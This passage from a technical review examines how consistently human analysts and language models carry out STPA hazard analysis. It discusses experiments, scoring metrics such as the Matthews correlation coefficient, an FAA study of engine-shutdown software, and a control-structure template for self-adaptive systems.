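Carlucci and colleagues did not give their sources to a second team, so it is unknown how much that team's results would have differed from theirs. Other researchers have measured disagreement between analysts by having several people analyse the same system.

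## Experiments with human analysts

When people repeat an STPA of the same system, their two lists of risks can differ a good deal. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) reports this finding from a test of STPA and two other methods. One, EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links), looks for risks by breaking links in a network of tasks and people. The other, Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System), also looks for emergent risks, which appear when risks in different parts of a system interact.

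Hulme and colleagues had three groups of participants apply three methods, including STPA, on two occasions. They measured intra-rater reliability by comparing each participant's second analysis with the first, and validity by comparing the analyses with an outside reference. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

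Carlucci and colleagues expect teams to differ because STPA calls for interpretation. This experiment suggests that teams may also differ because individual analysts are inconsistent. If people do not reproduce their own results, two analysts who interpret a system the same way may still produce different lists, because each leaves out things they would have included on another day. Some of the change between occasions may be due to learning, since everyone had already used the method once by the second occasion.

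Hulme and colleagues did not measure how well the participants agreed with each other. They also scored the risks, which come late in an analysis. Someone who listed different risks the second time may have drawn a different control structure, or may have kept the same one and thought of different contexts. The scores do not distinguish these cases, so they are not direct evidence about the role given to a learned component.

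### Scoring a list of risks

"Weak to moderate" refers to a correlation coefficient, and its size depends partly on a number that is hard to count in a hazard analysis. Hulme and colleagues used signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar and human vision. It treats one list as a prediction and another as the truth. For validity, the truth is the reference list. For intra-rater reliability, it is the same person's second list. Every possible risk then falls into one of four groups:

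- Hit (H): the risk is on both lists.
- Miss (M): the risk is only on the list that counts as the truth.
- False alarm (FA): the risk is only on the list that counts as the prediction.
- Correct rejection (CR): the risk is on neither list.

Researchers calculate three scores from these counts:

- Hit rate = H / (H + M)
- False alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR)
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

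The MCC is 1 if the lists match completely and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

Suppose that experts have listed 20 risks for the train door, and an analyst hands in 18, of which 12 match. That makes 12 hits, 8 misses and 6 false alarms. To count the correct rejections, someone has to decide how many risks the analyst could have listed. The table shows the scores for two possible answers (the numbers are invented):

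| | 40 possible risks | 200 possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejections | 14 | 174 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| MCC | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The analyst's work is the same in both columns. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a related experiment, uses a scale on which 0.2 is weak, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is strong. On that scale, the analyst's score rises from fairly weak to better than moderate because the researcher imagined 160 more risks that nobody listed.

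STPA has no fixed list of possible risks. Step 3 comes closest to one, because an analyst who follows Thomas's stricter procedure judges a definite number of contexts for each command, such as sixteen for the train door. A researcher could count correct rejections there, but only by giving all the analysts the same control structure and variables, which removes much of what they might disagree about. The number of loss scenarios an analyst might write has no obvious limit.

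The F1 score, 2H / (2H + FA + M), avoids this problem by ignoring correct rejections. In the example it is 0.63 whatever the number of possible risks. The 2023 experiment uses the MCC instead because it includes all four counts. That is a good reason when the answers come from a closed list, but a weak one when researchers have to invent the number of correct rejections.

False alarms are also hard to interpret when the experts' list of risks may be incomplete. If an analyst reports a risk that is not on the list, the analyst may be wrong or the experts may have overlooked it. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS against an analysis that two of the researchers wrote and other specialists reviewed, so a hit in that test means agreement with those two researchers.

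Individual participants in the Net-HARMS test did poorly against the reference, but pooling their analyses significantly improved validity. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against relying on pooling because it collects false alarms as well as hits. In the train door example, pooling can raise or lower the MCC, depending on the number of possible risks. Suppose a second analyst also finds 12 of the experts' 20 risks and has 6 false alarms, all different from the first analyst's. If they share 7 hits, their combined list has 17 hits and 12 false alarms. With 200 possible risks, the MCC rises from 0.59 to 0.67, but with 40 it falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28. Pooling may be worthwhile for a hazard analysis even when the MCC falls, since missing a danger is usually worse than checking one that turns out not to matter.

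### Thirty people explain one collision

The 2023 experiment did compare analysts with each other, but it tested three methods for explaining past accidents, so it is only indirect evidence about STPA. STAMP-CAST is the closest of the three to STPA. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) uses STAMP and a control structure to work out why control was inadequate in an accident. AcciMap arranges the causes of an accident by system level and draws links between them. AcciNet assigns causes to tasks in a network.

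The researchers contacted 71 people who worked in ergonomics or safety, and 30 of them completed the experiment. The published summary calls them expert analysts, but only two rated their own expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high. At a one-day workshop, the participants learned each method, practised it for half an hour in small groups on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions. They repeated the whole procedure four weeks later.

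The test used the March 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. For the STAMP-CAST part, participants received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the accident. They matched each factor with a mechanism, then chose a type of control or feedback failure from the CAST classification. They did not have to find any causes or draw anything.

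The researchers compared the results of each of the 30 participants with that participant's earlier results. To measure inter-rater reliability, they compared the second analyses of ten experienced participants with each other.

| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person four weeks apart, mean hit rate | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Same person four weeks apart, mean MCC | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
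| Different people, median hit rate | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Different people, median MCC | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The researchers wanted a hit rate above 0.8, and no method came near it. STAMP-CAST did significantly better than the others when different people used it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the 90 comparisons per method count each of the 45 possible pairs of ten people twice.

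The averages also hide large differences between individuals. When participants repeated the matching of factors to mechanisms, the gap between the highest and lowest hit rate was 0.88, so one participant repeated at most 12% of their matches and another at least 88%. In the 90 comparisons between different people, the hit rate was above 0.8 in 14 for the matching and in only three for the choice of failure type.

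People agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with their own earlier work, possibly because the ten people in the inter-rater comparison were among the more experienced. All ten had also just had their second round of training, whereas the comparison over time compared people's work after the first round with their work after the second. The figures for the same person may therefore understate how consistent a well-trained analyst would be.

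The false alarm rates were low for every method, but the scoring makes this almost inevitable. If two people match a factor with the same one of the 14 mechanisms, they score one hit and 13 correct rejections. Two people who agreed on only 5 of the 17 factors would then have 12 false alarms and 65 correct rejections, a false alarm rate of 0.16, which is within the researchers' limit of 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that the number of correct rejections was high, and suggest rules for deciding in advance which answers are plausible.

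The researchers think STAMP-CAST may have done best because its control structure represented the system well and its classification was simple. They also say the results would have been worse if participants had built the control structure themselves. The table therefore shows agreement among people who were given the same diagram, with a role already assigned to every component. The car's driving software surely included trained components, but no participant had to decide whether the part that recognises pedestrians was a sensor or a controller.

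The choice of failure type is a little closer to the decision about what role to give a learned component. In the pedestrian example, the same missed detection could count as a fault in a controller or in its input. Participants who had the same diagram still agreed on the failure type only slightly more than half the time (median hit rate 0.56).

An earlier comparison, by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019), used four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. According to the summary in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, the causes that different analysts identified overlapped by 65% with STAMP-CAST and by 38% with AcciMap. Since the analyses were independent, the STAMP-CAST analysts presumably drew their own control structures, in which case 65% would be fairly good agreement. But if two analyses used each method, the 65% comes from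 a single pair. The overlap between methods was as low as 8%, though part of this gap may reflect different ways of describing the same cause.

Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams apply a version of AcciMap in healthcare. The teams found 15, 31 and 21 causal links. They agreed more about people and equipment at the bottom of the system than about the organisations above. If the same holds for STPA, analysts who add the developers to the pedestrian detector's diagram should expect more disagreement about the developers' loops than about the brakes, though that would not be a reason to leave the developers out.

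These researchers also tested validity in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), using the same three accident methods. Participants' results again correlated weakly to moderately with those of experts. The researchers treated the experts' answers as the truth, so the experiment measures whether people can learn to reproduce an expert analysis.

### Student groups and three techniques

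Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault tree analysis and FMEA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis, who worked in three groups of seven. The STPA task included drawing the control structure.

The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system, none of which had a learned component. Each group used each technique once and analysed each system once. Group A, for example, used STPA on the train door, FMEA on the brakes and fault trees on collision avoidance. Each group had two hours of training and two hours of analysis for each technique.

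Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the software safety requirements in each group's final report. They defined recall as the number of requirements from one technique divided by the number from all three. Coverage is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those about missing feedback or wrong output. The table gives the mean for each technique, with the standard deviation across its three reports in brackets.

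| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.23 (0.06) | 0.33 (0.03) | 0.44 (0.04) |
| Coverage | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.63 (0.15) | 0.70 (0.10) |
| Minutes | 88 (9) | 94 (5) | 116 (4) |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most effective of the three techniques but takes beginners the longest. Their measure of recall limits how far the results support this. The three mean recall values add up to 1, so recall here is each technique's share of all the requirements found. Nobody listed the requirements that each system needed, and a group could raise its recall by splitting one requirement into two. The types used to measure coverage come partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA.

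The time limit probably mattered too. The published mean, median and standard deviation for STPA are consistent with times of 112, 115 and 120 minutes, so one group seems to have used the full two hours. The STPA groups might have found more with more time.

The low standard deviations are weak evidence that STPA gives similar results whoever uses it. The published figures imply that the three STPA groups had recall of about 0.40, 0.46 and 0.47, but each group analysed a different system, so these numbers mix the effect of the group with that of the system. They also depend on how many requirements the other two groups found for the same system. Two groups could also have the same recall without writing any of the same requirements.

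The experiment shows even less about individuals, because the seven members of a group compared their requirements at the end and a note-taker wrote up one common list. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner analysed only these final reports. The seven separate lists could have shown how much results vary between people with the same training who analyse the same system with the same technique. Only the questionnaires record any differences between individuals. For example, students' responses to the statement that they had never felt confused while using STPA ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

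*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with Net-HARMS, EAST-BL and FRAM on an invented workplace with risky manual work. Measured against a benchmark analysis, STPA had the highest hit rate, the second lowest false alarm rate and the highest MCC. But there were only four analysts, one for each method, so the person who used STPA may have been the best analyst of the four, or may have thought more like the people who wrote the benchmark. Hulme and colleagues, who had a group of people for each comparison, found no significant difference between STPA and two of these methods.

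A University of Queensland project, *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, compared STPA with three other methods in three cases: autonomous trucks working near people, automated longwall mining and the remote control of processing plants. The project included workshops with people from the industry. It aimed to find the most effective and acceptable technique for the industry, not to test whether two workshops using STPA would draw the same system in the same way.

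### Aviation regulators and an engine shutdown function

The *Handbook* claims that STPA can uncover accident causes unknown to the analysts, but gives no cases. A project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides some. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and tried it on real systems. More than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

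The participants worked in groups and alone, and submitted individual projects for review. The systems had already passed the standard safety processes, so the participants could compare their results with the conclusions that industry and regulators had accepted. Another team then supplied data on problems that had occurred with these systems in service. Neither the participants nor the people who followed the standard processes had known about these problems.

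In the slides *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, vanHoudt and Thomas show part of an analysis of TCM, software inside an engine's digital controller. TCM can shut down an engine stuck at high thrust, for example while the pilots are trying to abandon a take-off. Its inputs are the thrust the pilots have commanded and the thrust the engine is producing.

The diagram on the slides shows TCM as a controller, with "shutdown" as its control action. Its UCAs include not shutting down an engine stuck at high thrust during an abandoned take-off, and shutting it down too late, when the aircraft is going too fast to stop. They also include shutting down an engine in flight, or during a landing when the pilots need reverse thrust.

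The analysis traces the UCA for the in-flight shutdown to TCM's process model, which wrongly shows the aircraft as on the ground. The model also shows the engine as stuck, because actual thrust is high while commanded thrust is low. The next question in the slides is how TCM could get such feedback when nothing has failed. It may be that the two values briefly disagree because an engine needs time to slow down after a pilot pulls back the thrust levers.

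The regulators' project found three design flaws that could be catastrophic. In one, two failures together cause the software to shut down both engines. In another, a single failure, acting through several software systems, shuts down both engines in flight. In the third, nothing fails, but three systems interact so that both engines shut down if the pilots move the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

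Two events in service matched these findings. In 2016, TCM shut down both engines of an aircraft, which caused only delays. In 2018 it happened again, and the aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the fault, because no component had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly match those STPA had identified, and nobody had noticed that the design in the 2018 case broke a regulation.

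This is much better evidence of validity than agreement with an expert list, because the engines really did shut down. But it is evidence only of hits, since the slides do not give the number of other flaws the participants reported or how many of those were real. The slides also present the three flaws as joint findings, without the number of participants who found each one, so it is unclear whether another group would have found them. If the organisers chose TCM because they knew it had caused trouble, the participants were looking at a system with a serious flaw to find, and the result shows less about what STPA would find in an ordinary one.

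Thomas co-wrote both the *Handbook* and the project's report. The percentages in the slides are consistent with a group of sixteen participants, at least fourteen of whom favoured STPA on most questions. Fewer, 69%, thought it would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight control software contributed to two crashes, more reliably than current practice, while 6% said it would not and 25% did not answer. Everyone knew the causes of the crashes by then, so these answers are opinions rather than results of a blind test.

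TCM has no learned component, but it illustrates why roles matter. An analyst who saw TCM only as protective equipment would mainly ask whether it might fail to shut down a runaway engine. An analyst who treats it as a controller also has to ask when a shutdown would itself be dangerous, and the flaws were of this kind. The filter in the Have Leash test aircraft is a similar case.

TCM's inputs are easy to describe, so the analyst can reason backwards from "actual thrust high, commanded thrust low" to what might be happening to the aircraft. As with the pedestrian detector, this would be much harder with a trained network, and the project did not test that case.

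### Giving analysts different diagrams

The experiments scored risks, causes and requirements. These scores don't measure how often people give the same component the same role, or compare people who received different diagrams of one system. A training exercise in Zürcher Fachhochschule's *STPA Tutorial, Part 2* (2016) comes closer. The trainers set the system boundary, accidents and hazards in advance, then hand out several variants of the control structure for a railway crossing and ask the group to discuss the differences.

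Researchers could turn this exercise into an experiment. They might give every group the same hazards and documents, but draw the pedestrian detector as a sensor for some groups and as a controller for others, then ask all of them to complete steps 3 and 4. Differences between groups with the same drawing would show how much the results depend on the analysts. Any additional difference between groups with different drawings would show the effect of the role. If there were no additional difference, the result would support Leveson and Thomas's view that confusing commands with feedback seldom matters much.

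The comparison should cover loss scenarios and requirements as well as UCAs, and would need several groups for each diagram. In the Uber experiment, people with identical diagrams and a ready-made list of causes had a median hit rate of only 0.57. With one group per diagram, variation of that size could easily hide an effect of the role.

Other groups could receive only the interface specifications and draw the control structure themselves. If nearly all of them drew the detector as a sensor, the design would largely determine the detector's role in practice. If the groups disagreed, the researchers could ask which document or choice of boundary led each group to its drawing.

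## Language models as the analysts

An STPA takes people hours, and anyone who analyses the same system twice may remember the first attempt. This kept the experiments with human analysts small and made their results hard to interpret. A language model needs only minutes and can start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore ran one STPA procedure with five language models on the same three systems in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*.

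### One procedure, five models

An engineer gives their tool a short file with the system's name, a description in ordinary prose and a list of candidate control actions. The engineer can also pick a "starter pack" for a field such as aviation or medicine, which suggests common losses, hazards and controllers. The analysis then has five stages:

1. The language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure in its own words.
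2. Ordinary code goes through this control structure and makes an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type.
3. The model fills each slot with a UCA or with a reason why that type does not apply.
4. The code makes a further slot for each UCA, and the model fills it with a safety constraint.
5. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording, doubtful references to standards and missing links. If they find an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless the engineer gives a written reason.

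A model that lists UCAs freely may miss some. Stage 2 prevents this, but only for the controllers in the diagram, so if the model draws a component as a sensor, the code makes no slots for it. The tool also stops before step 4, where Leveson and Thomas expect an analyst to find what step 3 missed because of a mislabelled arrow.

The systems were an automatic emergency brake, a patient-controlled infusion pump, and an autoland controller for an unmanned aircraft. Tetteh and colleagues set each model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word, and fixed the seed, the number that determines any remaining random choices. They repeated the analyses with two other seeds for every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the mean number of UCAs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets as a percentage of the mean.

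| Model | Emergency brake | Infusion pump | Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 152 (2.6%) | 207 (5.6%) | 212 (6.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 112 (0%) | 120 (0%) | 72 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 (9.8%) | 99 (2.3%) | 96 (23.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 53 (8.7%) | 64 (6.2%) | 60 (11.5%) |

With the first seed, the averages across the three systems ran from 45 UCAs for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude.

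These figures seem to include the slots that a model marked as not applicable, because every count published for a single run is a multiple of four. The number of safety constraints is a better guide to how many UCAs a model wrote, since each UCA gets one constraint. Claude averaged 177 constraints, about five times GPT-4o's 35.

Each pair of controller and control action gets four slots, so the totals imply that GPT-4o drew about 11 pairs per system and Claude about 46. The code applied the same four questions to every pair, so the totals differ because the models' control structures differ. The models also differed on which system had more pairs. Gemini drew 28 for the brake and 18 for the autoland controller, while Claude drew about 38 and 53.

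As with DeepSTPA, a longer list may only split the same dangers into smaller parts. Tetteh and colleagues did not check whether Claude's constraints covered any danger that GPT-4o's missed.

### Why repetition is not agreement

The variation between runs was at most 12% in eleven of the table's twelve cells. The exception is DeepSeek's analysis of the autoland controller, where the published mean and standard deviation fit two completed runs, of 80 and 112 slots, rather than three.

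Tetteh and colleagues describe their procedure as stable across five vendors, but this holds for four at most, because they did not repeat GPT-4o's analyses with the other seeds. Stable here means that each model gave about as many UCAs in the repeat runs as in the first. This is a form of intra-rater reliability. Inter-rater reliability would require different models to produce the same analysis, and the models' results in the table differ widely.

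Even as intra-rater reliability, the result is less impressive than the same figure would be for a person. The seed has little effect at temperature zero, so a model that gives the same answer three times has largely repeated the same calculation. Anthropic's service ignores the seed, so Claude's three runs were plain repeats, yet they still differed slightly. Claude also analysed the tool itself in two separate experiments with the same seed and instructions, and produced 224 slots in one and 248 in the other.

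The percentages also compare only the lengths of the lists, so they would miss a case where two runs each made 112 slots from different controllers. People in the Uber experiment matched only about half of their own answers after four weeks, but that figure measures whether the answers themselves were the same, so it isn't comparable to the 12%.

Tetteh and colleagues measured content in one way. They searched each analysis for words associated with 29 principles for a good safety tool and measured how consistently the same principles appeared across runs. But the principles cover matters such as citing evidence and retaining little data, so two analyses of the brake could score the same on all 29 and still list different dangers.

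Using several models comes closer to using several analysts, but the models have probably learned from much of the same public text, including published STPA examples. If two models list the same hazard, both may have taken it from one source. Two engineers who learned from the same textbook have this problem too, though they have usually also worked on different projects.

### Scoring agreement between two lists

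To compare two models' analyses, a program has to match corresponding items on their lists. The tool originally matched items by their identifiers, so it reported 100% disagreement when two models gave the same controllers synonymous names.

Tetteh and colleagues replaced this with a measure of word overlap. The program removes filler words from two items *a* and *b*, which leaves the sets of words T(a) and T(b), and calculates

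overlap = |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

The overlap between two items is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The program matches the pairs with the highest overlap first and rejects any pair that scores 0.4 or less. The agreement between two lists is the number of matched pairs divided by the length of the longer list.

For the emergency brake, one loss Claude listed is "Loss of driver confidence and trust in vehicle safety systems". DeepSeek listed "System failure leading to loss of consumer trust in automotive safety systems". Without filler words, Claude's item has seven words and DeepSeek's has nine. They share four (loss, trust, safety, systems) of the twelve different words, so the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. The program treats them as different losses, though most engineers would call them the same.

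Sentence embeddings deal with this better. A small language model turns each item into a list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program counts two items as the same if the similarity is high enough. The two methods gave these rates of agreement:

| Items compared | Word overlap | Sentence embeddings | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% | 61.1 |
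| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% | 51.1 |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% | 3.3 |
| UCAs | 22.2% | 75.2% | 53.0 |
| Safety constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% | 42.8 |

Two analyses agree on a fifth or three quarters of their UCAs, depending on the matching method. Tetteh and colleagues treat word overlap as a safe minimum and embeddings as an upper bound. But word overlap can also overstate agreement. For example, the invented UCAs "the brake controller commands the brakes too early" and "the brake controller commands the brakes too late" share four of six words, an overlap of 0.67, so the program would match them although the dangers are opposite. Embeddings may well make the same mistake, because the sentences are about the same thing.

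The row for controllers is the most relevant to roles, because two models that both list a component as a controller have given it the same role, at least in name. But the rates come from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, GPT-4o-mini, both from one company. The models were analysing the tool itself, and the rates are averages over five versions of the instructions. Tetteh and colleagues give no such rates for the brake, the pump or the autoland controller.

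Embeddings raise the match rate for controllers by only three points, so the two models must have used nearly the same words for them, most likely because they copied names from the description of the tool. If the lists are short, a single controller can also change the rate a lot. For example, if one model lists four controllers and all of them appear on another model's list of five, the rate is 80%. Even when the names match, the two models may have given a controller different commands or put it above different processes.

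For the three physical systems, Tetteh and colleagues compared only the losses, by reading them. Four of the models listed between seven and thirteen losses for the brake. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that every model found the same core themes, including environmental damage and financial cost. That is roughly right, but DeepSeek's list for the infusion pump includes neither of those two. Its list for the autoland controller begins with deaths among the aircraft's occupants, although the aircraft is unmanned.

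For the brake, the lists from Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each include a loss caused by needless braking, and Llama's does not. Llama's list may be better here, because a collision is the same loss whatever caused it, and needless braking is a cause, which belongs later in the analysis. Llama would still get a lower score for agreement.

The formula also limits the agreement between a short list and a long one. Even if all 45 of GPT-4o's entries matched entries among Claude's 183, the agreement would be 25%. Tetteh and colleagues have released the files from all their runs, so someone could work out how much the five models agreed on the brake's controllers.

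### Comparisons with analyses by people

Practising engineers have not yet scored the tool's analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still to be done. Other researchers have compared language models with people, usually after people have done part of the work.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, leave steps 1 and 2 to people. Their software gives GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure, and asks it for UCAs and then for loss scenarios. An engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. They tried this on the wheel-brake example from the *STPA Handbook*, asking for 50 UCAs and 50 scenarios, and had people familiar with STPA label the results:

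| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, one earlier study of language models doing STPA found fewer than half of the outputs correct, and another found about half. They point out that the earlier work used GPT-4, an older model that could not take a picture as input, while their own model was given the whole diagram.

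The result of 49 correct scenarios out of 50 is weaker than it looks. The prompt's list of hazards included several that the *Handbook* uses for other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the scenarios trace to hazards like these. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with an airliner's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had defined a scenario as incorrect if it does not concern the system, but the annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. If all 22 were irrelevant to the system, 27 of the 50 (54%) would be correct, which is close to the earlier results.

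By contrast, the UCAs stayed on the subject, because every UCA has to start from a control action in the control structure diagram. People had drawn that diagram, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o would have drawn the same one. It also gives no count of the UCAs that the model missed, and GPT-4o may have seen the *Handbook*'s own analysis in training.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked the model which hazards lead to which losses, for 75 pairs from five of the *Handbook*'s examples. It found every link in the *Handbook* and added others. For radiation therapy, half of its links were extra. One of these links a bystander's needless exposure to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". Raeisdanaei and colleagues think that Leveson and Thomas overlooked this link, but Leveson and Thomas may have meant that loss to cover only injuries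 not caused by radiation. Either way, a score against an expert's answers depends on how the expert understood a few words.

In their ChatGPT study, Qi and colleagues took published analyses by people as the standard for both the brake and the electricity system. They tried three ways of working:

- They named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole STPA at once. It found some new UCAs and missed some of the experts'.
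- They prompted ChatGPT separately for each step without examining its answers. It found all the experts' UCAs and more.
- They examined each answer and used it to write the next question. This found the most UCAs and took the most time and skill.

Matching the experts may not have been very hard, because the published brake analysis lists only four UCAs for the brake command, and one of them is little more than the statement that giving no brake command causes a hazard. In the third way of working, the result also depends on the people who asked the questions, so another team with the same model might get a different result.

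Models working alone have done worse in other tests. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out both STPA and FRAM. ChatGPT was generally more thorough, but neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. A procedure like Tetteh's partly avoids the lack of follow-up because code passes the results of one stage to the next.

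*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on HAZOP, in which a team checks an industrial process for deviations such as too much flow or none. Between 19% and 37% of the scenarios the models wrote were semantically valid, and the safeguards they suggested were mostly procedures. Those percentages are far below the 98% for loss scenarios in the wheel-brake test, but the systems and methods were different, and the judges' strictness probably was too.

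Training a model on finished analyses might make it agree better with people. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, Martins, da Silva and colleagues trained a small Llama model to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents that describe how an aviation system should operate. About 80% of what it extracted was right, and it found about 81% of what it should have. But AI wrote 99 of the 134 documents in their data, so the scores partly measure how well one model reproduces examples made with another. The scores also cover only step 1 of STPA, before any component has a role.

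### How much the prompt decides

The wording of a prompt affects the analysis that a language model produces. Qi and colleagues compared three prompts for 38 control actions in the electricity system. The first was a plain question. The second told ChatGPT that it was a safety expert and asked for specific answers without repetition. The third followed the form of a UCA, naming the sender, the command and the receiver, and asked for every type of UCA with its context and hazard. The third prompt gave on average 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action than the second, but the share of its UCAs that were correct was about six percentage points higher than with the second prompt and nine higher than with the plain question. Engineers who weigh completeness and accuracy differently would therefore choose different prompts and get different analyses from the same model.

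Tetteh and colleagues found similar effects when they had their tool analyse itself. The prompt normally includes the 29 principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together made an average of 97 slots over three runs with the principles and 143 without them. The researchers also wrote three descriptions of the tool, of 66, 227 and 490 words, that all contained the same components. From these, the models made 60, 48 and 80 slots respectively. A description that adds no components should not change the control structure much, so this variation comes from the wording.

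The list of candidate control actions probably matters more than any of this. For the pedestrian detector, an engineer who puts "pedestrian alert" on the list has already chosen drawing B, in which the network is a controller. If the list has only "brake", drawing A is the natural result. The language model may add its own actions, and judging by the range from 11 pairs to 46, some models add many. But nobody has given these models a description without control actions to see which roles they would assign.

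The three physical systems do not test the treatment of learned components either. Tetteh and colleagues describe the brake as a conventional system with no language model in it, and do not say whether a trained detector feeds it. The models that analysed these systems date from 2024 and 2025. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 analysed only two AI tools, Tetteh's own and a code-review assistant. It made 156 and 140 slots, while Sonnet 4 made 224 and 232, so a newer model does not necessarily draw a more detailed diagram.

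The learned component in Tetteh's tool is the language model that writes the analysis, and Tetteh and colleagues had settled its role before the experiment. They name five controllers: the language model, the automatic checks, the part that compares models, the gate that holds back faulty reports, and the engineer. The language model's control actions are to generate losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints.

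Tetteh and colleagues tested whether the tool, when used to analyse itself, would produce the eight principles about how such a tool should be run. These include logging every call to a model and recording which version was used. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4 between them found all eight. Tetteh and colleagues take this as evidence that the principles follow from the tool's design.

The evidence is weaker than that because the prompt contained the eight principles, seven of which tell the model to look for a particular UCA. In the runs without any principles, which are a fairer test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found 4.7 of the eight UCAs on average, compared with 3.0 when the prompt included the principles. Models can therefore identify several of these UCAs without the principles, though the description they worked from already listed the control actions.

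Hong and colleagues placed the language model in their hiking assistant differently, as something that data scientists act on when they change its version or instructions. An analyst could likewise treat the model in Tetteh's tool as a process that the tool's code controls, since the code sends it a prompt and gets text back. By the *Handbook*'s signs of control, this seems at least as good a way to draw the model, because nobody has to obey its text, the gate can hold back the report, and the engineer can overrule the gate.

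In this drawing, the language model has no unsafe control actions (UCAs) of its own. If it cites a safety standard that does not exist, that mistake is a reason the engineer might approve a bad report, and the engineer or the automatic checks must catch it. Tetteh and colleagues' drawing instead requires the language model not to invent standards, but the model's developers cannot guarantee that it will comply. In practice, the tool's prompt tells the model not to invent standards, and the tool also checks the output.

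## Rules meant to make analysts agree

For consistency, Tetteh and colleagues instruct their language models to use the same framework for every control action, give an equivalent analysis when an engineer rephrases a question, and warn the engineer if another run could give a different result. The second instruction is hard to satisfy, because the models' analyses changed with the length and wording of the description they received. Rules for human analysts usually fix part of the analysis in advance, such as the layout of the diagram or the wording of a scenario.

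### A ready-made diagram for self-adaptive systems

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, offer a ready-made control structure for systems that change their own behaviour while they run. In one of their examples, a controller keeps the water in a heater at the right temperature, and when conditions change, a second piece of software adjusts how strongly that controller reacts. They call the heater and its controller the managed system, and the software that adjusts them the managing system.

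The managing system follows a common design called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. In the water heater it works roughly like this:

- The Monitor gets data on the flow of incoming water and records it in the Knowledge, a shared store.
- The Analyzer uses the Knowledge to work out which settings would suit the conditions.
- The Planner picks one of them.
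- The Executor carries out the change.

An analyst arrives at the full diagram in seven steps:

1. Draw the managing system and the managed system as two boxes, with adaptations going one way and monitored values coming back.
2. Open up the managed system. It needs at least one controlled process, and usually has a controller. Sensors and actuators are optional.
3. Add inputs and disturbances from outside, if they matter.
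4. Add Probes, which collect data for the managing system, and Effectors, which apply its changes.
5. Divide the managing system into Monitor, Analyzer, Planner and Executor. All four count as controllers.
6. Add the Knowledge, as a process model that the four controllers share. It can hold models of the managed system, the environment and the goals, as well as working models that predict the effect of a change.
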